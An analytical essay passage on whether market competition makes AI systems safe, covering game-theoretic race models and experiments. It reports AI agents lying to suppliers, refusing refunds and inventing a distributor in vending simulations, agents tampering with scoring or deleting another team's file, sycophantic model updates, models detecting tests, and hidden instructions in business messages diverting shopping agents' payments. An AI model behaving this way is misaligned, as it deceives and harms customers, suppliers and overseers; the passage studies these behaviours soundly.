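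The guarantee still holds when models are personalised, but under a new condition. Each provider's utility must split into separate parts, one for each user, and a weighted sum of the providers' parts for a given user must come close to that user's own goal. A provider can then improve its offer to one user without changing what it tells anyone else, so the earlier proof applies to each user separately. In every equilibrium, every user gets nearly what an aligned provider would have given her.

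With a uniform model, every user can end up with almost nothing even when the same condition holds exactly. The proof is an example, given here with concrete numbers. Two users each want to know which of 20 equally likely answers is correct. A right answer is worth 0.9 to a user, declining to answer is worth 0.05, and a wrong answer is worth nothing. Two providers know the answer. The first gains 1/3 if user 1 answers correctly and 2/3 if user 2 declines, and the second gains the same amounts with the users swapped.

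If both providers stay silent, a guess is worth 0.9/20 = 0.045, so both users decline and get 0.05. Each provider gets 2/3. A provider that released a helpful model would help both users at once and get only 1/3, so both stay silent. With personalisation, the first provider tells user 1 the answer, the second tells user 2, and both users get 0.9. Each provider then gets 1/3, less than the 2/3 it got when both were silent. Collina and colleagues compare this to a 1988 result about prices, in which firms that can charge every customer a different price lose their profits to competition.

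A stronger condition restores the guarantee for uniform models. Each provider's utility must be close to a weighted sum of the users' utilities, so it wants some mixture of them to do well, and every user must have a positive weight with at least one provider. If a provider can also release a model that is best for everyone, for example by disclosing all it knows, each user gets within 2ε/λ of the benchmark, where λ is the largest weight that any provider gives her. If no such model exists, a provider can use the first message to ask users who they are and then treat them differently. Users have no reason to lie, because each already gets the conversation that suits her best. The guarantee is sound, but a provider that wants its users to do well is already mostly aligned, so competition has less to add.

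This guarantee gives little protection to users whom no provider cares about much, because a small λ makes the permitted loss large. Collina and colleagues estimated these quantities from opinion surveys, with groups of Americans as the users and language models as the providers. For the worst-covered group, 1/λ was about 7 with the best single model and more than 10,000 with the worst. Even when 1/λ is 7, an error of ε = 0.05 allows a loss of 0.7. Adding one or two models reduced 1/λ by orders of magnitude. The condition for personalised models was easier to meet, but when the researchers divided people by political ideology, the very conservative were always the hardest group to match.

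New users can also make a uniform model worse for existing users. In another example, a provider discloses everything to its only user, whose payoff is 1. When a second user arrives whom the provider would rather keep uninformed, the provider stops disclosing anything, and the first user's payoff drops to 2/3. With personalised models, the first user's guarantee would not have changed.

These results are a problem for people who put their hopes in open-weight models. Such models satisfy the assumption that a provider can't change its behaviour later, but they are also the clearest case of everyone getting the same model. A user can adapt a downloaded model, which the theory doesn't account for, but she can't add knowledge that the developer chose to withhold. Personalisation also carries a risk, because a provider has to learn a lot about each user to tailor its model to her, and that knowledge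 would help it flatter her more convincingly.

The 2026 theorems also cover cases where some providers know more than others, but the benchmark is then lower. Each user's outcome comes close to what she would get from an aligned provider that knew only the things known to every provider needed to meet the condition. If one company pulls far ahead, its rivals can't force it to share what they don't know themselves. Suppose the condition holds only when the companies that run open-weight models are counted. The best of these models was about three months behind in December 2026, so users could then count on competition for something close to an aligned model from September.

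## Harms that customers do not pay for

A market that served every user perfectly could still produce unsafe AI, because customers reward a company only for quality that they receive and can recognise. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, lists such market failures among the main obstacles to managing AI's risks.

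Some of the harm falls on people other than the customer, as when a car with faulty brakes hits a pedestrian. One of the report's examples is an AI system that makes sexual images of real people without their consent. A company that refuses such a request protects the person who would be depicted but loses the customer.

Other defects stay hidden even from the buyer. A patient who recovers, for example, often can't tell whether the medicine helped. Economists call such products credence goods. Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which researchers trained language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores hardly changed. Someone who asks a warm model whether chest pain can wait may get a kind but dangerous answer and, if the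 pain passes, never find out that it was dangerous.

Libertarians would leave this problem to private certifiers, such as the laboratories that have tested electrical goods for American insurers since the 1890s. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) points out that drug companies compete fiercely but rarely cut corners on safety, and credits strict approval rules, insurers, and buyers who prefer proven medicines. Insurers and buyers are private, but they know which medicines are proven largely because regulators demand trials. A certifier also needs tests that predict how a product will behave, and AI models, unlike electrical goods, increasingly detect when they are being tested and act differently.

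Safety research also benefits rivals who don't pay for it. Researchers have shown, for example, that removing certain material from a model's training data can keep the model from learning about biological threats. Once they publish the method, every developer can use it. Suppose such a method costs $30 million to develop and is worth $10 million to each of five developers. Together they would gain $50 million, but none would pay for it alone. A company could keep the method secret, but then only its own models would be safer.

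Developers do publish safety research, perhaps because it helps them recruit, or because one company's accident could bring new rules for all. But there is too little of it, and nobody knows how large the shortfall is. An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, suggested that developers could jointly own an insurance company that polices its members, sets minimum standards and supports shared research. That would need no regulator, but each developer might still prefer to use the research without joining.

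### Coase's reply

The standard libertarian answer to externalities comes from economist Ronald Coase's *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). In his best-known example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a farmer's land. Suppose they destroy $300 of crops a year and a fence would cost $200 a year. If the rancher is liable for the damage, he will build the fence. If he isn't, the farmer will pay for it. The fence goes up either way, and the law decides only who bears the cost. No official has to know what crops or fences are worth. The argument requires that rights are clear and bargaining costs are low.

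Both conditions can hold for AI. If a data centre's fans keep twenty households awake, its owner can pay the households or install quieter fans. But the woman in the sexual image can't negotiate with someone she has never heard of, so her rights protect her only if a court or the police enforce them.

A risk spread over everyone on earth is much harder to bargain over. Suppose a developer expects to make $10 billion from a model with a 0.01% chance of killing everyone. At the earlier price of $100 each, the world's 8 billion people would pay up to $800 billion to avoid that risk, far more than the developer expects to make. If the developer has the right to proceed, people could pay it $1.25 each to stop. But no one person's $1.25 would change the outcome, so each person does best by letting the others pay. Collecting the money might cost $2 per person, or $16 billion, which is more than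 the developer's profit. And once the public had paid one company to stop, others would have a reason to threaten to release dangerous models too.

If people have the right not to be exposed to a project's risks, any one of them can block the project, as with Soares's apocalypse insurance. Infants and people not yet born can't consent at all. Somebody could bargain on everyone's behalf, but an agent whose deals bind people who never hired it is much like a government.

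Coase wrote that regulation might improve matters where smoke harms a large number of people, because bargaining among them would cost too much. He also warned that regulation has costs of its own and that doing nothing is sometimes best. His argument therefore supports comparing the options in each case, which is not enough to establish Thesis A.

### Safety in a supply chain

Bargaining should work better among a few companies that already do business together. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, analyses such a market mathematically. One provider sells access to a language model, and several firms build competing products on it. In Tsoy's example these are travel agencies with chatbots, and a typical accident is a chatbot that gives a customer bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The companies move in this order:

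1. The provider decides how much to invest in making its model safer.
2. Each firm bargains separately with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much further safety training to pay for.
4. The firms choose how much to produce and compete for customers.

Only the firms bear the cost of accidents, through lost reputation or fines. The provider cares about safety because firms will pay more for a safer model. A firm's cost per unit of output is

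a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β.

The provider supplies an amount n of safety training data, the firm supplies an amount k, and b measures how much accidents cost. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general data help less with travel bookings than the agency's own. Extra data reduce accidents faster when β is larger. The term a is the rest of the firm's cost.

Each firm has a target for the total, k + n^ρ, and makes up any shortfall the provider leaves. If the provider invests more, the firms invest less, but the total never falls.

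Competition leads the firms to set higher targets than would maximise the industry's profit. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand, but part of its gain comes from its rivals' losses. With five firms, β equal to 1, and products halfway between unrelated and identical, the formulas give each firm a target about 53% above the level that would maximise the industry's profit.

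This supports Thesis B, but less than it may appear to, because firms can invest more than is best for their industry as a whole and still invest less than they would with fewer rivals. In the same example, increasing the number of firms from two to five lowers each firm's target by about 17%, because each sells less and has less to gain from lower costs. With many firms, the total rises again because the provider can spread its safety work over more customers.

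The provider may invest too little in safety because it receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a safety project would cost it $10 million and save ten agencies $1.5 million each. If the provider and each agency split the gain equally when they bargain, the provider recovers only $7.5 million, so it won't start the project. The agencies would be willing to cover the remaining $2.5 million together, but each negotiates alone, after the provider has decided whether to invest. When Tsoy extends the model to several providers, the fees fall but the investment in safety stays the same.

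One of the extensions illustrates Coase's argument. If the law moves part of the firms' existing liability to the provider, the provider raises its fees to match, and nobody's profits or safety investment change. But this result covers only costs that some company was already paying, and the victims of an accident take no part in the bargaining.

Tsoy also examines minimum safety rules. A minimum for the firms' products has no effect if the firms already exceed it, but a higher one increases the total safety that the firms and the provider supply. A minimum for the provider's model never lowers that total, and a moderate one can raise the industry's profit, because it makes the provider do work that its customers wanted but could not organise themselves to buy. If the rule is too strict, firms may stop using the model, or the provider may leave the market. Customers who then switched to an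 open-weight model would generally get less safety training, since no provider would be adding to it.

Libertarians can point out that Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, which they doubt. They can also cite an earlier model by Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, in which weak rules reduce safety. Tsoy does not find that effect and attributes it to the earlier model's simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

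Tsoy's model excludes catastrophic risk. It covers ordinary errors that steadily decrease with more training data, such as toxic replies and unqualified advice. A travel agency cares about these errors because its customers notice them and complain.

### A race to finish first

When companies compete to be first rather than to sell the better chatbot, taking precautions can make them lose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal publication 2016) gives the best-known model of such a race. Each of n developers has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, because precautions slow it down. The developer with the highest score wins, and its AI then works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

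A developer gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works and 0 if there is a disaster. If a rival's AI works, the developer gets 1 − e, where e stands for enmity, or how much the developer minds losing. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the developer as a disaster.

The table compares two firms with μ = 1 and e = 1, where neither firm knows its own capability or the other's. A careful firm chooses s = 1 and a hasty firm chooses s = 0.8. Each cell gives firm A's expected payoff, then firm B's.

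| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.32, 0.54 |
| A is hasty | 0.54, 0.32 | 0.40, 0.40 |

If two firms are both careful, each wins half the time. If only one is hasty, it wins 68% of the time and its AI works in 80% of those cases, so it succeeds about 54% of the time. Each firm does better by being hasty whatever the other does, so both choose haste. Both then end up worse off than if they had been careful, and the chance of disaster rises from zero to 20%.

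Once both firms are at 0.8, either can raise its payoff from 0.40 to 0.42 by cutting its safety further, to 0.7. The firms stop cutting at the Nash equilibrium, where each firm's safety level is s = μ/(en), or full safety if that number is above 1. With two firms, s is 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%, and it rises to 80% with five firms. Lower enmity makes disaster much less likely. If each of the two firms valued the other's success half as much as its own, both would choose full safety.

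In this model, if each firm learns its own capability, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 67% with two firms and from 80% to 83% with five, because firms that know they are weak take more risks to catch up. People seem to behave the same way. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more inclined to choose the unsafe option.

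When every firm knows every other firm's capability, the leader cuts more corners on safety when its lead is smaller, so the closest races are the most dangerous. Srinivasan, by contrast, finds it reassuring that no AI model has a huge lead.

More rivals can reduce the danger. If capability matters much more than haste (μ = 5), enmity is 0.5, and each firm knows only its own strength, going from two firms to five lowers the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1.3%. Only weak firms take risks in this case, and a weak firm is less likely to win against four others than against one.

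The model rests on the strong assumptions that the first AI to succeed settles everything, each firm chooses only once, and safety brings no commercial benefit. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) disputes the usual payoffs, arguing that racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people at most tasks) is not in an actor's own interest, partly because it makes opponents more likely to race. The two-firm example gives this some support. If the only alternative to full safety were a reckless safety level of 0.5, a firm facing a careful rival would get 0.44 by cutting safety and 0.50 by staying careful. Two careful firms would then have no reason to change, although a firm that expected its rival to be reckless would still match it. So the dilemma depends on firms being able to cut safety a little at a time, as real companies usually can.

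### When danger makes rivals careful

Firms that can watch each other and respond may behave better. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that continually choose how fast to advance, from a standstill to full speed. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed fraction g of full speed. A disaster that ends both firms' profits can happen at any moment while the leading firm is ahead of safety knowledge, but not otherwise.

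A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own progress and shrink at rate β with its rival's. If the rate of disaster beyond the safe point is constant, the outcome depends on how that rate compares with two cut-offs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α. With g = 0.5, α = 2 and β = 1, these are 0.5 and 1. If the disaster rate is below 0.5, firms that start level with safety can't sustain a safe pace. If it is above 1, keeping pace with safety is an equilibrium and permanent racing is not. Between the two, the firms may keep to the safe pace or race. Both would prefer the safe pace, but a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

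This is the best formal support for the view that self-interest can restrain AI companies without a government. But the restraint fails when the danger is low, and even a low risk accumulates over time. At a constant rate of 0.1, two firms that race forever are certain to have a disaster eventually. The firms also consider only their own profits, so the risk of a disaster that killed a million people but left the firms solvent would not slow them.

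The earlier result, that knowing a rival's strength makes a race more dangerous, applies when each firm chooses only once. In this model firms can respond to each other's moves, and that knowledge helps them sustain restraint. If firms can hide their latest AI systems for a while, this becomes harder at intermediate levels of danger, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds.

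Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, measures how much of the problem with racing is an externality. When three similar labs race, each counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates. Under a rule that set one pace for all three to maximise their joint payoff, another month of delay would be worthwhile if it lowered the cumulative hazard by 0.0025. A racing lab would need a reduction of 0.083, 33 times as much, to accept the same delay. Most of that difference comes from the prize for being early, and much less from the danger each lab ignores.

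In Gan's illustration, three racing labs get from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. At the common pace they take 69 months, with a 6% chance. The chance is 53% with two racing labs and 81% with four or five. These figures are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a published scenario, then set the strength of the contest so that three labs would choose to race that fast. The model therefore illustrates how much racing would raise the risk of catastrophe, but it isn't evidence that labs will race.

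The labs in Gan's model also respond to safety rules by moving computing power from customers into research, which speeds them up and offsets part of the rules' benefit. A rule that raises the share of computing power every lab spends on safety from 5% to 25% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 54%. Because of this response, a minimum safety rule is less effective in a race than in Tsoy's supply chain.

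One remedy in Gan's model should appeal to libertarians. If every lab published its capability research immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the same pace. In practice, however, labs publish late and incompletely, and releasing a model's weights reveals only part of how its developer made it. Foreign rivals, which Gan doesn't consider, could also read the research.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that when an industry's fixed resources are split among more firms, the firms shift resources from safety to speed. It also finds that above a critical market size, profit-seeking firms race to AGI even though they all expect to lose on average from reaching it.

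### Speed against safety in practice

Bengio and colleagues describe the same pressure in today's market, where a company that delays a release for more tests may lose customers to a less cautious one. But they also report behaviour that the simplest race models would not predict. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that new models would help novices make biological weapons, and added safeguards before release. Twelve companies published or updated plans for managing severe risks, most without a legal duty to do so. Bengio and colleagues note that evidence on how well voluntary measures work over time is limited.

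These precautions are evidence against the claim that competition leads companies to abandon safety entirely. They are weaker evidence that companies would accept a long delay, because they could still release their models with these safeguards. A filter on questions about viruses costs some money and inconveniences some biologists. A company that holds back a finished model for a year could lose its place among the leaders, and the race models describe this choice between delaying a release and keeping up with competitors.

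Governments face a similar choice, and opponents of regulation often say that safety rules would let a foreign rival take the lead. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, replies that such leads don't last. The performance gap between American and Chinese systems shrank from 9% to 2% in thirteen months, so a country that drops its rules gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. This is a good argument against abandoning rules for the sake of a lead, but it also means that a country with a small lead could lose it quickly by slowing down alone, as its government fears.

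## What experiments show about AI under competitive pressure

The race models predict what companies will do under pressure from rivals. Experimenters have studied the narrower question of what happens to an AI model's honesty when it is trained to win over an audience or put in charge of a shop. Most of the customers in these experiments are simulated, so the details of each set-up matter a lot.

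### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open-weight models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, on three tasks. The models wrote sales pitches from Amazon's descriptions of electronic goods, campaign statements from candidates' biographies, and social media posts from news articles. They had instructions to stay truthful. Training went like this:

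1. The model writes two messages about the same product, candidate or event.
2. Twenty simulated people, all played by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini with different life stories, comment on the messages and choose one.
3. The model learns to imitate the message that most of them preferred, along with the reasoning behind it. In a second version of the training, it also learns to predict the audience's comments.

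El and Zou then tested the models on 1,024 new items per task. A larger model, GPT-4o, compared each message with its source and looked for harmful content.

The abstract, unchanged in El and Zou's version for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, reports that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The sales figure means that simulated customers preferred the trained model's pitch to the untrained model's in 56.3% of comparisons. On social media, a 7.5% boost in engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation.

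Percentage rises can also look dramatic when the starting rate is low. These are the shares of messages that GPT-4o flagged:

| Behaviour | Qwen: untrained | Qwen: trained on choices | Qwen: choices and comments | Llama: untrained | Llama: trained on choices | Llama: choices and comments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting a product | 0.91% | 1.43% | 1.27% | 2.28% | 2.41% | 2.60% |
| Populist campaign rhetoric | 26.69% | 30.01% | 29.87% | 23.02% | 24.45% | 24.97% |
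| Campaign disinformation | 5.70% | 6.97% | 7.23% | 5.08% | 6.41% | 6.41% |
| Social media posts encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.60% | 1.69% | 1.86% | 0.98% | 1.24% | 1.37% |
| Social media disinformation | 1.66% | 3.97% | 4.79% | 7.78% | 6.64% | 5.53% |

The 188.6% rise is Qwen's, from 1.66% to 4.79%, or from about 17 to 49 of 1,024 posts. Llama's rate fell from 7.78% to 5.53%, even though audiences liked its posts better after training. In the other four rows, both models got worse, usually by less than two percentage points.

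Two of the headline comparisons also join results from different runs. The 6.3% gain in sales came from Llama trained on choices alone, and that version's rate of misrepresentation rose by 5.7%. The 14.0% rise belongs to the version that also learned from comments. For elections, the abstract sets Llama's 4.9% gain in votes beside Qwen's 22.3% rise in disinformation. (This doesn't always exaggerate the problem. The Llama version that gained 4.9% produced 26.2% more disinformation.)

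Qwen's sales pitches don't fit well with the idea of a bargain, in which a model trades honesty for competitive success. After training on choices alone, the model beat its untrained version in 50.08% of comparisons, which is almost no improvement, yet misrepresentation rose by more than half. That increase is about five extra pitches in 1,024, so it may be chance. If it is real, the model became less honest without selling noticeably better.

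GPT-4o's checking seems reasonably sound. People who reviewed 100 of the messages mostly agreed with it, though it missed four of the ten they thought encouraged harm. El and Zou averaged three runs of the checker, which reduces noise in the checking but not chance differences between training runs. When they replaced the audience's life stories with demographic profiles, most of the harmful behaviours increased again.

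### The missing control

El and Zou compared their trained models only with untrained ones. They did not train a control model on messages picked at random, or on messages that the audience rated individually rather than against each other. Their results therefore don't show how much of the change came from competition and how much from further training of any kind.

The experiment also involves less competition than the title suggests, because both messages come from the same model during training. A monopolist could do the same thing by showing customers two versions of an advertisement and keeping the one that sells more. The experiment is therefore evidence about what happens when developers train a model for approval, but it can't show whether a market with five sellers would be more deceptive than a market with one.

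The simulated customers could not catch a lie because they saw the messages but not the product descriptions. One trained model advertised a watch case made of "soft and flexible silicone material", a material the description never mentioned. A real buyer who received hard plastic could return the case and leave an angry review, and American law already forbids deceptive selling. El and Zou acknowledge that real people might punish fabrication, which would reduce the effect.

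That defence works better for watch cases than for the other two tasks. One post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 when the article said at least 78, and few readers would check. Voters who were misled can't take back their votes the way a buyer can return a watch case. If the result holds in the real world, it should hold most strongly in politics and news, where people lose little by being wrong and seldom find out.

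OpenAI's service rejected the election material when El and Zou tried to use it to train GPT-4o mini. Libertarians hope for private rules like this one, but it covers only models that a company keeps on its own computers, so anyone can still train Qwen or Llama on whatever they like.

### AI agents running shops

Andon Labs, a San Francisco start-up, tests whether AI agents can run a business. In its *Vending-Bench 2* simulation, a model gets $500 and a vending machine, and has a year to find suppliers, set prices and deal with complaints. Only the final bank balance counts toward the score. A run involves 3,000 to 6,000 messages, according to TechFeed. In the Arena version, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. They know that their rivals are AI systems but not which ones.

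In February 2026, Inc. reported that Claude Opus 4.6 offered a customer a $3.50 refund and then decided not to pay it. The model ended its year with about $8,017, far ahead of the previous leader. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, from June, reports that a newer Anthropic model made up a competing distributor to get a better price. In July, Opus 5 ignored complaints from customers who wanted refunds, although Anthropic had just described it as the least deceptive of its recent models, according to TechFeed.

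Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) has the most detailed results. Three new models each ran a vending machine alone six times and then competed in four Arena games. The table also includes OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which had the highest solo score but did not take part in those games.

| Model | Average balance alone | Average balance in the Arena | Conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
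| GPT-6 Astra | $15,515 | did not take part | Never lied |
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 | Lied to suppliers, kept goods it had not paid for, sold stock it had promised to withdraw |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 | Lied to suppliers and rivals, hid duplicate deliveries, refused most refunds |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 | Lied to suppliers, refused refunds |

Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure or its reasoning showed that it had made the number up. In one run, Opus 5.5 multiplied the prices it had been paying by about 0.79 and told a new supplier that the results were its old distributor's prices. In another, it was paying $1.35 for a soda but told a second supplier that it paid $1.00, and that supplier matched the invented price.

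Both of these lies come from solo runs, in which Opus 5.5 had no competitors. A model that has to maximise a bank balance has a reason to mislead its suppliers even without rivals. Competition may make the lying worse, but testing that would require comparing how often each model lied alone and in the Arena, and Andon Labs doesn't report those rates.

Nor did dishonesty reliably pay. The top scorer never lied, while the two models that refused refunds earned the least of the four. In an Arena match in April, GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 with clean tactics while Opus lied to suppliers and denied refunds, according to Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026). (Its source was a post by OpenAI's chief executive, who had an interest in the result, citing Andon Labs.)

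One apparent counterexample is *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench*, subtitled "Better Alignment, Worse Performance", which reports that Opus 4.8 stopped lying about refunds and also earned less. But honesty may have had little to do with the lower earnings, because the model also had a memory problem. At its highest setting, it produced about five times as much reasoning as its predecessor, so it had to condense its records more than twice as often. It also did badly on another Andon Labs test.

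These results are mostly encouraging for libertarians, with one large exception. A vending machine's owner would be glad to get sodas at $1.00 and would have no reason to replace the model that got that price by lying. Competition for customers protects the supplier no better than it protects the buyer of the car with faulty brakes.

The models may also have known they were in a simulation. 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Claude Fable 5.2 recognised the test in November and recalled details from the paper about it, such as how the simulation sets demand for each product. The model thought a supplier's bankruptcy was a trap and customers' complaints were exam questions, ordered timidly, and came twelfth. A model that thinks its suppliers are fictional may lie to them more readily than it would to real people, or it may behave better because it expects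 to be graded, and we can't tell which from the simulation.

### AI agents doing the shopping

People may soon leave much of their shopping to AI agents, and then the agents' judgment will matter more than their owners'. Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025), working mainly at Microsoft, tested that judgment in *Magentic Marketplace*, a simulated market where AI agents represented 100 customers and 300 businesses. Each customer's agent had a request, such as a meal with certain dishes at a restaurant with certain amenities. It searched for businesses, exchanged messages with them, compared their offers and paid.

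The best models came close to the ideal result when the search tool returned the right businesses, but did much worse with more ordinary search results. All the models were too quick to accept the first offer they received, so replying fast helped a business 10 to 30 times as much as offering better quality. Companies in a market like that would spend their money on speed.

The researchers also had some businesses cheat, for instance by inventing awards or hiding instructions to the customer's agent in their messages. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted every trick, but GPT-4o and some of the open-weight models sent all their payments to businesses that used hidden instructions. The market alignment theorem assumes that the user correctly weighs what she hears, and some of these shopping agents didn't. The models are now old, and because the researchers wrote the tricks themselves, the experiment doesn't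 show that businesses' agents would deceive customers unprompted.

Andon Labs has since moved from simulations to real customers. In its *Make Me a Million-Bench*, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five businesses, with $1,000 for each business. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that the rules forbade cold outreach and required easy refunds, and that all 15 businesses lost money. Claude's businesses made 11 of the 12 sales. GPT-6.2 Astra sold nothing but came first, with an average loss of $89, because it spent little on advertising.

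Twelve sales are far too few to draw conclusions about honesty. But real customers were much harder to win than simulated ones, so there is reason to be careful with results from audiences that must choose one of two messages and can't reject both.

### The flattering update to GPT-4o

The best-documented case from a real product is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI released on 25 April 2025, when GPT-4o was the main model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted examples of the model praising terrible ideas. OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days later, and explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had been validating people's doubts, fuelling their anger and urging them to act on impulse.

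Among other changes, OpenAI had added a training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under ChatGPT's answers. It thought the changes together had weakened the main signal, which had kept flattery in check, and noted that users' ratings can favour agreeable answers. Before the release, a few expert testers had said the model's manner felt slightly off. But users in a trial seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead with the release, which it later called the wrong decision.

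This is close to a real-world version of El and Zou's experiment, with hundreds of millions of users and real ratings. Users judged one answer at a time, and flattering answers got good ratings. The same user base then complained enough to get the update withdrawn within days. Libertarians can fairly point out that no regulator would have acted as fast.

It is less clear that competition caused the reversal. Three days is too short for many people to cancel a monthly subscription. OpenAI was responding to embarrassment and complaints, which a monopolist might also have done, though a company with strong rivals has more reason to worry about them. Users also noticed the flattery because this update was so clumsy. A slightly more flattering model might have passed the same trial and remained in use.

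A few months later, users pushed in the opposite direction. In August 2025, OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. It reported that it had cut the rate of sycophantic replies from 14.5% to under 6% on tests meant to provoke them, but many people protested that they had lost a warmer companion. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying users within days, though not the version it had withdrawn in April, and then made GPT-5 friendlier. Some of the protesters just preferred the older model's style, which is a good reason to want it. When OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in early 2026, it said that only 0.1% of users still chose it each day. That figure understates demand, because most users were on the free version and couldn't choose it.

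### Cheating rates, and whether buyers care

Buyers can only reward honest models if some models are more honest than others, and the differences are large. On 1 December 2026 the security start-up Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its safety tests that includes the cheating rates of 20 models working as agents.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test in which each agent faces 25 scenarios in 11 settings, with five repetitions. An agent counts as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches its goal in a way that defeats the purpose, or violates a limit it should have respected. In one scenario, an agent is asked to free up space in shared file storage and deletes a 9,100-megabyte file that another team is still using.

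GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and GPT-6.2 Sol in 1.1%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and four open-weight models in 16.6% to 44.1%. xAI's Grok 4.7 and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated most often, in 50.9% and 62.8% of runs. There were too few scenarios to reliably rank models with similar rates, and the plausible range for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is too large for this uncertainty to explain.

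These rates depend on the test. Gray Swan's ranking is quite different for resistance to hidden instructions, where Google's newest models were among the strongest. The tests also don't measure what agents learn from one another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) found that cheating spreads between agents.

Gray Swan is the kind of private certifier libertarians have in mind. It keeps its test questions secret so that developers can't train on them, and it pays for the public tests itself. It also sells private evaluations to developers, which gives it a reason to stay on good terms with the companies it ranks, although it has a written conflict-of-interest policy. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports that the tracker is meant partly to help businesses judge the risks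 of using a particular model.

The tracker was four days old on 5 December, so it is too early to tell from sales whether businesses will act on it. Older figures show that business customers do change providers, but not why. Menlo Ventures' *2025 Mid-Year LLM Market Update* estimated that OpenAI's share of companies' use of paid models fell from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's rose from 12% to 32%. Yet only 11% of the companies it surveyed had switched provider in the previous year, and 66% had upgraded to a newer model from their existing provider. Market shares can shift this much with little switching when the market is growing fast, because new customers can choose different providers from existing ones. Menlo, which has invested in Anthropic, thought that performance influenced customers' choices more than price did.

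Performance and honesty are hard to separate in such data. A company that bought whichever model Artificial Analysis ranked first or second in November 2026 would have got Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra, both of which rarely cheat, even if it had not considered cheating. This may be more than luck, since an agent that fakes its work is not much use, but it may not last. The UK AI Security Institute's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in every one of the institute's capability evaluations, and CyberScoop adds that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability. The institute's researchers attribute the differences to training methods. If they are right, developers can reduce cheating when they want to, but buyers who look only at capability give them no particular reason to.

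A better test would compare sales of models with similar ability and price after Gray Swan publishes a bad result for one of them. If Grok 4.7 lost business customers to an equally capable model that cheated less, that would be evidence for thesis B.

### When user choice helps and when it doesn't

In the findings that favour user choice, the person choosing was also the person harmed, and the harm was easy to see. ChatGPT's users could recognise absurd praise, and a company whose agent fakes a piece of work will often find out when the work fails. Honest models were also available and did not perform worse, as GPT-6 Astra's vending machine showed, so a buyer who wants an honest agent does not seem to have to give up much performance, at least for now.

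Users rewarded harmful behavior when it was pleasant or the harm was hard to notice. The strongest evidence is the user ratings that helped make GPT-4o worse, because they came from real people using a real product. *Moloch's Bargain* is much weaker evidence, because the absolute changes were small, the audience was simulated and the experiment lacked a control. The protests over GPT-4o's removal are stronger evidence than that paper but weaker than the ratings, since people may knowingly prefer a warmer model.

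Some of the harms fell on people who had no say in which model was used, such as the supplier who accepted an invented price and the team that lost its file. In the supplier's case, the lie made the model more valuable to its owner. Better-informed buyers of AI models would not fix that problem, and might even seek out the models that haggle most dishonestly.

None of these experiments varied only the number of competing companies, so none measures the effect that thesis B is about. Andon Labs came closest by running models both solo and in Arena games, and models lied in both.

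## Whether AI systems would keep one another in check

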